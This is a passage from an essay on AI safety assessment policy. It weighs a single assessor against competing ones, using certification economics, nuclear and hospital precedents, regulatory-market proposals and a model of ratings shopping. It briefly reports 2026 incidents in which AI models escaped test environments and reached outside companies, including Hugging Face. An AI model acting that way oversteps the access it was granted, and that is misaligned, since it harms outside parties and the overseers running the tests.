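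Pass/fail results are common. Certifiers such as UL typically keep the exact test results confidential, according to Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades*. A pass/fail result may be enough for a toaster, but an official deciding whether to allow the release of an AI model would also want to know how close the model came to failing, and on which test.

### Why bribery may favour a monopoly

In Lizzeri's model, the certifier keeps its promises. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) considers a certifier that can take bribes. It promises to report the exact quality of each product and tests one seller after another for as long as buyers trust it, but it could sell any of them a false certificate.

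Suppose again that quality ranges from 0 to 1 and testing is free, and that the certifier charges a fee of $0.25. The better half of sellers then buy an honest certificate. Products without one have an average quality of 0.25 and sell for $0.25. If the certifier falsely gives a bad product the top grade, the product sells for $1 instead, so its seller would pay a bribe of up to $0.75.

If a certifier takes a bribe, buyers discover the real quality after the purchase and never trust it again. It therefore has to weigh the bribe against its future income from honest work, which averages $0.125 per seller. Because the bribe is six times that amount, a monopolist will stay honest if it values its future income at least as much as the honest fees from six sellers.

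If two certifiers split the market equally, each can expect only half the future income of a single certifier, but the bribe is just as large, so each would have to value the future twice as highly to stay honest. They could charge more instead, but then a rival has a reason to undercut them. Strausz finds that price competition pushes the fee down to the lowest level at which a certifier can remain honest, and at that level honesty is possible only if one certifier serves the whole market. He therefore calls honest certification a natural monopoly. Sellers may even have to pay more than an ordinary monopolist would charge, because a lower fee would not keep the certifier honest.

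The two models come to different conclusions because they worry about different kinds of misconduct.

| | Lizzeri | Strausz |
|---|---|---|
| What the certifier may do wrong | Reveal too little | Lie in return for a bribe |
| What it does by assumption | Keeps its promise about what it will reveal | Promises to reveal the exact quality |
| What keeps it in check | Rivals that reveal more | The loss of future customers |
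| Whether buyers must discover the truth later | No | Yes, every time |

Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, model a certifier that sellers can bribe. If the certifier doesn't care enough about the future, it can resist bribes only by making its grades less precise. A false certificate is worth more when certificates reveal more, and if every certificate looks the same, a seller has no reason to bribe anyone for a better one.

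### Applying the models to AI

Strausz's argument depends heavily on buyers catching every false certificate, an assumption that Anno Stolper also singles out in describing the model. People who rely on AI assessments can rarely catch false ones. If an assessor wrongly reports that a model can't help make a biological weapon, nobody may ever try to use it for that, or the mistake may be discovered only after an attack. An assessor that can expect its false reports to go undetected has less reason to stay honest, whether or not it has competitors.

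A monopoly created by law also differs from Strausz's, in which the certifier stays honest because it would lose all its customers if caught being dishonest. If the law required developers to use one body, they could not leave after a scandal, and governments might hesitate to close it because nobody else could do the work. Strausz mentions Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's false accounts, but other firms could take over Andersen's clients. A government can credibly threaten to replace a sole AI assessor only if it has kept a replacement ready.

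Lizzeri's argument also needs changes. His certifier reveals little because doing so is most profitable, whereas METR accepts no payment for evaluations and a government institute has no profits to protect. Either could still publish little, perhaps because developers insist on redactions or officials want to avoid embarrassment. A law could require a monopoly to report in detail, but it would then have Strausz's problem, because developers have more to gain from influencing detailed findings.

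### The comparison with aviation

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) makes the best-known public argument for strong central authority. It proposes that the United States model AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether a type of aircraft is safe enough to fly. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

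Amodei's proposal needs a single authority to make that decision, but several organisations could do the testing. He says the evaluations could be done by a government agency or by a set of private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The framework Anthropic published with the essay also leaves the number of evaluators open. It would require developers to regularly engage "at least one qualified independent evaluator", as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also suggests public or pooled funding to help new evaluators start up, which would make little sense if Anthropic wanted only one evaluator.

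Aviation is only partly an example of a single tester, because the FAA lets authorised employees of manufacturers do part of the certification work. A single regulator can still depend on the company for much of what it knows. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House of Representatives committee criticised the agency's oversight of this delegation.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, look at aviation and eight other auditing systems, including those for radio devices, financial accounts and medical software. They divide an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

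The researchers explain the difference mainly by what they call criticality. Public bodies do more of the work where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and checking compliance is expensive. They also do more where a few companies dominate the market. Advanced AI meets most of these conditions.

Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that give the tester access to some or all of a model's inner workings. Private assessors under public oversight would do much of the rest, including audits of governance and security and tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs. They suggest appointing these firms from a pool according to their expertise. Their first, rough estimate is that a public body may need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large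 as the United States or the European Union.

The study gives good reasons for governments to have their own testers, but it is weaker evidence that public testing works better. Stein and colleagues compared who does the audits in nine systems. They did not measure how many accidents the audits prevented, and they say they did not establish cause and effect. Public bodies may dominate aviation auditing because they do the work well, or because they started early and nobody replaced them.

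### One inspector for the nuclear industry

American nuclear power has a single private body much like the one AI developers were reportedly discussing in 2026. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All the companies that operate the country's 90 or so commercial reactors belong to it and fund it.

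INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators at work for roughly two weeks. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them among the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

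This arrangement makes good use of scarce experts and common standards. It also gives each company a strong reason to care about the others, since another meltdown could turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after Three Mile Island, but federal regulation also tightened and the companies gained experience, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed.

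INPO's limits became clear at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. According to Rees, INPO had pressed the owner for years to improve its management, with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then criticised the company's response so severely that its top executives left. INPO's criticism had much more force once the regulator had closed the plant.

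INPO is the nuclear industry's only peer inspector, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the plants and keeps its own inspectors at them. A body like INPO would also be weaker in AI. Electricity companies mostly served separate regions, so they could share what they knew about safety without losing customers, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same users and guard their methods. A disaster would hurt all of them, but one of them might benefit from a rival's smaller failure.

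### Hospitals with a dominant accreditor

Hospital accreditation allows a more direct comparison between a dominant assessor and its smaller rivals. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays only hospitals that meet federal safety conditions. A hospital can show that it meets them through a government-approved private accreditor or a state agency inspection. The Joint Commission is by far the largest accreditor. From 1965 federal law automatically recognised its accreditation, but Congress ended that special status in 2008.

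In 2018 Miranda Lam and colleagues compared patient outcomes at 4,400 hospitals in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Private organisations had accredited 3,337 of the hospitals, with the Joint Commission accrediting 2,847 of these, or 85 percent. State agencies had inspected the other 1,063. The data covered more than 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over admitted for 15 common medical conditions or six kinds of surgery.

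| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' overall rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals had significantly lower readmission rates for medical conditions than state-inspected hospitals, while patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. The difference in deaths from medical conditions did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deaths and readmissions did not differ significantly between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by its smaller rivals, a finding that matters more for the choice between one assessor and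 several.

Hospitals accredited by the large assessor did not have detectably better outcomes than those accredited by its smaller competitors. This is evidence against the idea that the large assessor's experience and reputation made it much better, and against the idea that competition for clients made the smaller accreditors dangerously lenient. But all the accreditors have to satisfy the same federal conditions, which may matter more than how many accreditors there are. Hospitals also choose their accreditor, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. And since no part of the country had a single compulsory accreditor, the study provides little evidence about a full monopoly.

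### Capture and delay

A sole assessor is an attractive target for influence because a developer that wins it over can affect every assessment, whereas a developer facing four assessors has to win over each of them. The sole assessor's staff may also be easy to influence, because experts who want to leave have few potential employers other than the companies they assess.

A government body may depend less on the industry's money but be more exposed to politics. Hatheway notes that the Trump administration reorganised the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which industry sources described to *The New York Times* as "sidelined". The Center calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. If it were the only tester, a new administration could weaken all American testing by changing one office.

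A single body can also create a queue. If three developers finish their models in the same week, two may have to wait or accept a shorter test. Stein and colleagues expect public bodies to need private auditors when there are many audits. In the part of his essay about medicine, Amodei writes that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to pass through the American and European regulatory systems, partly because regulators assume that most will fail or prove unsafe. He adds that AI could overload those systems with new candidates. Much of that time goes into clinical trials, so the figure doesn't measure the delay caused by having one regulator. But AI developers now release models within months of each other, and even a short queue would put pressure on the assessor to hurry.

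### Blind spots and shared failure

One assessor with one set of methods will tend to miss the same problem in every model. Suppose an assessor has a 20 percent chance of overlooking a dangerous ability. If a second assessor has the same chance but uses completely different methods, both will overlook it only 4 percent of the time. If the second uses the same tests, it will probably overlook whatever the first did, so the chance that both miss the ability stays close to 20 percent. Several assessors therefore help most when their methods differ, but different methods make results harder to compare. Assessors could provide both variety and comparable results if they all ran a common set of tests and then added their own.

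When a sole assessor makes a serious mistake, all its earlier work comes into doubt. Strausz gives the example of Germany in 2002, when the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because one laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. Other laboratories could continue testing. If that laboratory had been the only one in Germany, the government would have had to question every result in the country, with nobody to repeat the tests.

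A market with many assessors can have the same weakness as a single body if developers rely on the same contractor. In 2026, models from Meta and Google reached outside companies during tests run by the security company Irregular. The incidents may have had different causes, but OpenAI has also used Irregular, so three of the six companies that signed the White House Accord have relied on it. A common flaw in its test environments could therefore affect half the signatories, even though each was free to choose another assessor.

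## The case for several competing bodies

A sole assessor that every developer must use has little reason to look for better or cheaper ways of testing. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want private companies to compete to find such methods. They proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019), when Clark worked at OpenAI, and expanded it in a later article (Hadfield and Clark, 2026).

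Clark and Hadfield argue that developers attract billions of dollars and many of the best engineers to make AI more capable, while governments have smaller budgets and older tools, such as written rules and inspections. If the law required developers to buy regulation from private companies, investors would have a reason to pay for new ways of controlling AI. Clark and Hadfield imagine that the safety team of a developer such as OpenAI could leave to found one of these companies. They also expect developers to share more data with a private regulator, which is bound by contract, than with a government that might misuse the data.

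### How a regulatory market works

In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, which concerns biological weapons, the government announces a deadline for every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find out what harm the model could do. The government also states that it wants high confidence that even the most advanced attacks on the model would not help terrorists or other non-state groups produce dangerous toxins.

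Red-teaming companies apply for licences, and a group of experts decides whether their methods are good enough. Developers choose a licensed company, pay its fee and can later switch to another. The experts keep checking the companies' work and make the licence requirements more precise as they learn. The experts can suspend or revoke the licence of a company that does not meet the requirements.

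In the full proposal, these companies are private regulators. Besides carrying out assessments, they can write detailed rules for their clients and, if the government authorises it, fine them.

Licensed regulators are supposed to compete only on cost and method, because all of them have to achieve the required outcome. One might employ fifty biologists to question a model, while another builds software that searches for dangerous answers automatically. If both achieve the outcome, developers will prefer the cheaper one, and its rival has to improve or lose clients. A developer looking for a lenient regulator shouldn't find one, because a regulator that fails to achieve the outcome loses its licence. This works only if the government notices the failure.

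### Two voluntary versions

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission would license private bodies. These bodies would write safety and security standards and audit each participating developer once a year. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of a certified developer's model couldn't sue the developer for damages. Ball compares AI to electricity, whose suppliers aren't liable for crimes their customers commit with it.

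A developer loses the protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully, and the protection doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. It would probably not have covered OpenAI when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because this happened during OpenAI's own testing.

Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, campaigns for a similar scheme. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes competing independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would check whether AI systems meet standards set by government. The IVOs would write the technical criteria, according to another Fathom paper. The idea has gained political support. Fathom reports that in June 2026 two members of Congress named IVOs in a draft of the Great American AI Act, three months before California passed its laws on them.

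| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball | Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Who sets the goal? | Government sets the required outcome | Private bodies write the standards, and lawmakers could add targets later | Government sets the required outcome |
| What does a developer gain? | It meets a legal duty | Protection from lawsuits over users' misuse | A seal of approval and more legal certainty |
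| What happens to a bad assessor? | It can lose its licence | It can lose its licence, and all its clients then lose their protection | It can lose its licence |

Ball adds the penalty for clients to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body. If the commission revokes a body's licence, even its careful clients lose their protection from lawsuits, so they have a reason to avoid a body that is lax with others. But the penalty becomes harder to use as a body gains clients. If one body certified four of the six largest developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might look for a reason to let the body keep its licence even if it was lax.

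Ball also expects some bodies to specialise, for example in models that anyone can download and modify. Specialisation could produce better standards, but a body that is alone in its niche has no competitor.

A voluntary scheme is also weak because protection from lawsuits is a poor incentive where the harm would be greatest. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It has little reason to spend more than that on a certificate. Ball considers limiting the protection to incidents below some threshold, such as $500 million in damage. Victims of a catastrophe could then still sue, but developers would gain even less by joining.

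### Testing the premises on a rare catastrophe

Regulatory markets depend on five conditions. A government must be able to specify the outcome it wants and measure it without redoing the regulators' work. Failures must come to light soon enough for the government to punish them. New regulators must be able to enter the market, and competition must improve their methods.

Self-driving cars fit these premises fairly well. A government can set a maximum accident rate, as Hadfield and Clark suggest, and count the crashes of each regulator's clients. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon is much harder to fit into the scheme.

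Almost everyone agrees on the goal of preventing such attacks, but turning it into a requirement is harder. Hadfield and Clark leave experts to decide what "high confidence" means. A government could set a number instead. China's technical standard for generative AI, for example, requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. Officials can check this easily, but a similar rule would offer little protection against weapons. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

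A government also cannot judge regulators by counting attacks. Suppose careless regulation leaves a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic attack each year and careful regulation leaves 0.1 percent. After five years, the careless regulator still has a 95 percent chance of a clean record, compared with 99.5 percent for the careful one, so the government would learn almost nothing from their records. If an attack happens, the careless regulator loses its licence only after it has collected fees for years and the harm is done.

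The government could test the regulators instead of waiting for them to build a track record. Hadfield and Clark suggest something similar for drones, where officials would attack the software to see whether a regulator's procedures had made it secure. For AI, officials could hide a dangerous ability in a test model and see which regulators find it. This would give each regulator a track record within months and take much less work than retesting every model. But it would show only whether regulators find the kinds of danger that officials have thought of. The government would also need skilled people to plant these abilities, and Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to hire more technical experts.

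Supporters of several competing bodies also argue that overseeing five or ten regulators is easier than overseeing 1,000 companies. The argument is good for AI used in hiring or banking, but weaker for frontier AI, because only six companies signed the White House Accord and ten regulators would outnumber them.

The small number of developers also makes competition difficult. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers could not support a competitive market, because each regulator needs several clients and has to be at risk of losing some. Six developers could support only three regulators if each regulator needed at least two clients. Each would then lose half its income when a client left, which would make it hard to insist on a finding that a client disliked.

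Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could limit each regulator's market share. With six developers of equal size, a limit of one third would keep three regulators in business. But all three would be full, so a developer could switch only if another took its place.

New assessors seem able to enter the field. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes it as growing but still young, and Accenture and the investors in Vals AI have promised money, which suggests that capital is available. But it is doubtful whether many assessors could earn enough from frontier developers to stay in business.

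Whether competition improves methods depends on whether the government can recognise a better one. Suppose two regulators declare high confidence that a model is safe, and one charges half as much. It may have found a more efficient method or looked less carefully. If they were regulating cars, the government could eventually tell which from the accident rate. If the risk is that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the government would have to rely on tests of the regulators, and if those tests were poor, the developer would take the cheaper offer.

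Regulatory markets are therefore more promising for harms that happen often. Fathom's *IVOs in Action* applies the scheme to self-harm and teenage suicide. For these harms, a government could at least try to compare the records of different verifiers' clients, though it would be hard to tell which cases a chatbot had contributed to. Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes a one-day role-play with the evaluator Transluce, in which experts practised verification on self-harm content and on code with security flaws. Both cases are useful for practice, but neither is much like a catastrophe that may happen once.

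### Will careful regulators survive?

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to study whether careful private regulators could stay in business. In models of this kind, players tend to copy whoever is doing better, so profitable strategies spread.

In Bova and colleagues' model, companies race to bring a new AI system to market. A company that neglects safety moves faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. Suppose neglecting safety makes it 1.5 times as fast. The companies would then do better overall if they were all safe once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33 percent. Without regulation, however, each is tempted to outrun the others, and they learn to be safe only when the risk exceeds about 78 percent. Regulation is useful between these two thresholds, a range the researchers call the "dilemma zone".

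Regulators can be careful or careless. In the main example, a careful regulator has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless one catches nobody. Being careful costs a regulator 1 unit of profit. A company that gets caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how to behave, so they can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the regulator is careful.

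The government can pay regulators in two ways. It can offer a bounty, which a regulator receives only for catching an unsafe company. Or it can use what the researchers call vigilant incentives, paying every regulator but taking the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator's profit is:

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, careless regulator |
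|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When regulators earn bounties for catching companies that cut corners, careless regulators earn more than careful ones in every case considered. Companies that adapt to their regulator behave well under a careful one, so it has nobody to catch and can't recover the cost of its better tools, however large the bounty. Careless regulators then take over, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

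Under vigilant incentives, careful regulators earn more than careless ones when companies adapt to their regulator, because only the careful ones keep their payment. Careless regulators still earn more in the other two cases. If companies are safe regardless of their regulator, a careless regulator collects 1.2 units for doing nothing. If companies are always unsafe, even a careful regulator usually misses at least one and loses its payment. Careful regulators therefore survive mainly because companies respond to them, and the model still has periods when regulators grow complacent and unsafe companies return.

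The payment must also be high enough. When companies adapt to their regulator, it has to exceed

extra cost of being careful ÷ (1 − careless regulator's detection rate²).

If careless regulators catch no unsafe companies, any payment above 1 unit is enough to keep regulators careful. If they catch half, the payment must exceed 1.33 units, because careless regulators would sometimes keep their money by luck. A much higher payment would keep regulators careful even where the risk is low, which would slow companies down for little benefit.

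Bova and colleagues compare the market with a single government regulator that is always careful and just as good at catching unsafe companies. Unlike the market, this regulator deters all unsafe companies in the dilemma zone. The researchers still prefer the market when nobody knows how large the risk is, because private regulators stop investing where they can't deter anyone, while the government keeps slowing companies down even where speed would be worth the risk. But they also find that this overregulation hardly matters if a disaster would greatly harm outsiders. Their results therefore seem to favour the government regulator for catastrophic risks, though they don't draw that conclusion themselves.

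The model also leaves out much of what could go wrong. It matches companies with regulators, so no company can choose a lenient one, and it doesn't include bribery or capture. Its 50 companies and 50 regulators learn mainly by imitation, whereas a handful of frontier developers would probably plan further ahead. Vigilant incentives also require the government to detect when a regulator has missed something, which brings back the problem of failures that come to light too late.

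The warning about bounties also applies to reputation. Bova and colleagues point out that regulators who win trust and future work by exposing unsafe companies are in effect working for a bounty. A nonprofit evaluator whose donors give most after an alarming report could be in a similar position, even if no government pays it.

### Freedman and Scholl

Freedman argues that IVOs would separate facts from politics, with experts establishing how safe a model is and elected governments deciding how safe it has to be. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) add in *Fortune* that the public knows about the July 2026 hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them.

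These are good reasons to have an outsider check the developers, but a single public body could do that. Fathom also claims that governments lack the speed and expertise to do the work alone, and the argument for competition depends on that claim.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a July 2026 reply to Freedman, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that competition would make the verifiers worse. Developers will choose whoever certifies them fastest and most cheaply, so verifiers will do only the minimum the government requires. Scholl compares them with the credit rating agencies that approved risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. He also mentions the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who were fined just $745,000. Customers may not punish a lax verifier either, because some would rather have a more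 capable model and much of the harm would fall on other people.

Hadfield and Clark want regulators to meet the government's requirement as cheaply as possible, so doing the minimum is a flaw only if the requirement is too low or nobody can tell whether a verifier has met it. Scholl's main disagreement with Freedman is thus about whether failure shows soon enough to punish. If it doesn't, Scholl is also right to doubt that competition will improve methods, because a verifier that checks more thoroughly has higher costs but no visibly better record. His argument is stronger than Freedman's for rare catastrophes but weaker for frequent harms, since a careless verifier's clients would soon have visibly worse records, and the verifier could lose its licence while it still had a business to lose.

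Scholl also doubts that verifiers can protect facts from politics. He writes that vaccines are safe but still get caught up in political fights. This is a fair objection to Freedman's optimism, but it doesn't favor a single body, because a government could pressure one body more easily than ten.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from picking lenient ones. Scholl objects that it would also remove the reward for being a better verifier, and the case for competition depends on that reward. This is true of a simple lottery, but a government could give more assignments to the verifiers that found the most dangers in tests run by the government. That would keep some of the reward without letting developers choose.

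AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that governments require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has more reason to look closely than a verifier who is paid a fee. But an insurer can't lose more than it has, and it too can collect premiums for years before a rare catastrophe exposes its mistake.

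### Different ways of looking

Assessors that use different methods are less likely to share a blind spot. This argument is separate from the one for competition, because assessors can use different methods without competing for clients, and competitors can all use the same method.

Hadfield and Clark give an example of how variety might arise in a market. In it, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three examine the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one asks jury-like panels to judge individual cases. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. Country A accepts all seven, country B doesn't trust the panels, and country C doesn't trust checks of the data.

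Hadfield and Clark use the example to show that countries can keep their own standards without forcing every company through every test. It also shows that having a variety of assessors doesn't guarantee that a product gets examined twice. A company can enter countries A and B with only a check of its data, so nobody has to test how its system performs. A company needs a second method only if it wants to enter a country that rejects the first. For example, a company that chose the panels would need another method to enter country B. The second examination would result from country B's refusal to accept the first, not from competition between the regulators.

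Having several assessment methods can help a dangerous product pass if its developer may choose the method on which it does best. To get the full benefit of this variety, a government would have to require at least two methods for each model, or have a second assessor recheck some of the models.

Competition may also reduce variety over time. Once the licensing experts have accepted one method, copying it is cheaper and less risky for a newcomer than inventing another. If all the assessors run the same tests, officials may trust their agreement more than they should.

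Shared AI tools could also give assessors the same blind spots. Clark and Hadfield expect regulators to need AI to monitor AI, and the most capable models come from the companies under assessment. If five assessors use the same model to review their test results, all five may miss the same warning sign. A licensing authority that wants variety could ask each applicant to show that it finds planted dangers that existing assessors miss.

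## How choosing and paying the assessor changes the findings

A licensing authority could find out which assessors miss the most dangers by planting some for them to find. If the results became public, though, a developer that wanted to hide a danger could use them to hire an assessor likely to miss it.

One form of assessor shopping is picking a lenient assessor, which works only if some assessor is careless, less skilled or eager to please. A developer can also commission several reports and show officials only the best one. This works even if every assessor honestly reports what it found, and the developer doesn't have to lie, since the report it shows is genuine.

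### Three honest reports

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, each assessor independently has a 60 percent chance of finding it, and no assessor reports flaws that don't exist. The chance that officials learn of the flaw depends on which reports they see.

| Reports commissioned | Officials see every report | Officials see only the most favourable report | All assessors use the same test, under either rule |
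|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 21.6% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 7.8% | 60% |

If three assessors each have an independent 60 percent chance of finding a flaw, officials who see all three reports learn of it 93.6 percent of the time (1 − 0.4³). If the developer may show only the most favourable report, officials learn of the flaw only when all three assessors find it, which happens 21.6 percent of the time (0.6³). If the assessors use the same test and succeed or fail together, officials learn of the flaw 60 percent of the time whether they see one report or all three, because the reports agree.

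The disclosure rule can matter more than the number of assessors. Going from one assessor to three leaves officials much better informed if they see every report, but much worse informed if they see only the one most favorable to the developer. Both effects are larger when the assessors use different methods, which is otherwise a good reason to have several. Different methods give officials more chances to catch a flaw if they see every report, but give the developer more chances of a clean report to show them if they don't.

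Shopping also makes a clean report weaker evidence that a model lacks the flaw. Suppose half of all models have it. If the developer commissioned a single report and it is clean, the chance that the model is flawed falls from 50 percent to 29 percent. If the developer commissioned three and submitted the best, a clean report lowers the chance only to 44 percent. If officials see all three and all are clean, the chance is 6 percent. An official who receives one clean report can't tell whether it was the only one or the best of three.

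A developer can hide unfavorable reports without spending much, because it can commission reports one at a time and stop at the first clean one. With a limit of three reports, a developer with a flawed model would pay for about two on average.

A developer may also have an innocent reason to show officials only the latest report. If an assessor finds a flaw, the developer may repair the model and commission a new test. The old report then describes a model that no longer exists. But the developer may have fixed only the behaviour that the first assessor tested, so officials would still want the old report, labelled with the version it covers.

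Some assessors, such as SecureBio at Anthropic, still need the developer's approval to publish, so the developer can hide what they find. OpenAI can't easily present one assessor's report in place of another's because its four embedded assessors are mainly specialists. A developer that hired three assessors to test for the same danger could choose which report to present, unless its contracts or the law required it to disclose all three.

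### Why hard-to-judge products make shopping worse

Economists have studied assessor shopping most closely in credit ratings. A rating agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P) judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, on a scale from AAA down to D. The company that issues the bond usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free.

Issuers have paid for ratings since the 1970s, but Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, suggest that shopping became a serious problem only in the 2000s because the products became harder to judge. In their model, an issuer can obtain several ratings, publish the most favourable and auction the product to investors. They assume that each agency's forecast is unbiased. Agencies largely agree about a simple product, so a second rating is hardly worth buying. As products become more complex, honest agencies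 disagree more, and the issuer gains more by picking among their ratings.

Suppose a product is worth 100 points and the agencies' ratings follow a bell curve around that value. If the product is simple and the typical error (the standard deviation) is 1 point, the best of three ratings will average 100.8. If the product is complex and the typical error is 10 points, the best of three will average 108.5. Now suppose that each additional rating costs the issuer the equivalent of 2 points. For the simple product, a second rating raises the best score by only about 0.6 points, so the issuer won't buy it. For the complex product, the second rating adds 5.6 points and the third another 2.8, so the issuer will buy both, and the published rating will be too high even though no agency has changed its standards.

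The model also assumes that investors don't allow for the ratings they never see. This matters because an investor who knew that the issuer had picked the best of three ratings could subtract 8.5 points. The adjusted ratings would be right on average, though the investor would still lack the information in the other two. Officials are better placed than investors if the law lets them ask a developer how many reports it commissioned and demand them all.

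Frontier AI models are hard to judge. METR alone produced widely different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, so two honest assessors could plausibly disagree at least as much, which gives a developer a wide range of findings to choose from.

Frontier developers have less reason than issuers to shop for a lenient assessor. A better rating lets an issuer borrow more cheaply, but a developer that fears a bad report can choose not to commission one. Governments would give developers more reason to shop if they protected those with clean reports from lawsuits, as Ball proposes, or required a clean report before release.

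### Agencies that want the next job

The agencies in Skreta and Veldkamp's model are honest, but those in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) can inflate ratings to attract business. The second model also assumes that issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable ratings and that some investors take ratings at face value.

An agency in this position earns a fee for a good rating but may earn nothing for a bad one, because the issuer won't buy it. The agency has a reason not to inflate ratings, since it could lose future business if it praises a product that then fails. Suppose the fee is $1 million and the agency's future business is worth $20 million. If a false rating has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, it costs the agency $2 million on average, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If the chance is only 2 percent, the expected cost is $400,000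 and the agency does better by inflating the rating. Bolton and colleagues find that inflation is more likely when agencies expect to lose less from a damaged reputation, or when more investors are naive.

In the 2009 version of their work, Bolton and colleagues also conclude that two agencies are less efficient than one when issuers can shop, even if both follow the same rating policy as the single agency. Investors and the economy as a whole are worse off. Competition does harm here because a second agency gives the issuer another chance of a favourable mistake, even though neither agency becomes less honest. Strausz also favours a monopoly, but on the grounds that rivals reduce the future income that keeps a certifier honest.

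The result depends on investors trusting what they read. Some officials are more sceptical, especially those at safety institutes who can test models themselves. Ministers who see only a redacted summary are more like those investors, as are most members of the public.

Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay rating agencies before they learn the rating and that all ratings become public. The agency then earns its fee whatever it finds, and the issuer can't keep the rating secret. Paying in advance is easy for a single AI assessment, but the assessor still has a reason to please the developer if it hopes to win the next contract or get access to the next model.

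### What happened when a third rating agency grew

Moody's and S&P dominated credit ratings until a smaller rival, Fitch, expanded through mergers and acquisitions between 1997 and 2000. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used this expansion to study how Moody's and S&P responded to competition.

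Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare ratings across 24 industry groups from 1995 to 2006. They calculated Fitch's market share from about 1.1 million bond ratings and treated a larger share as a sign of stronger competition. They asked whether the established agencies' ratings became more generous or less useful to investors.

When Fitch's share increased by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), the average company's rating rose by 0.19 of a step, as if about one company in five had moved up a step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time, the effect shrank to about one company in nine and was only weakly significant. The increase was larger for companies with heavy debts, which presumably care most about their ratings.

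The ratings also became less informative. Investors demand a higher return on a bond that they consider risky, so accurate ratings should closely match the returns on bonds. In industries where Fitch was strong, the link between the two was about a third weaker than in industries where it was weak. The ratings also became worse at telling which companies would default, or fail to repay their debts:

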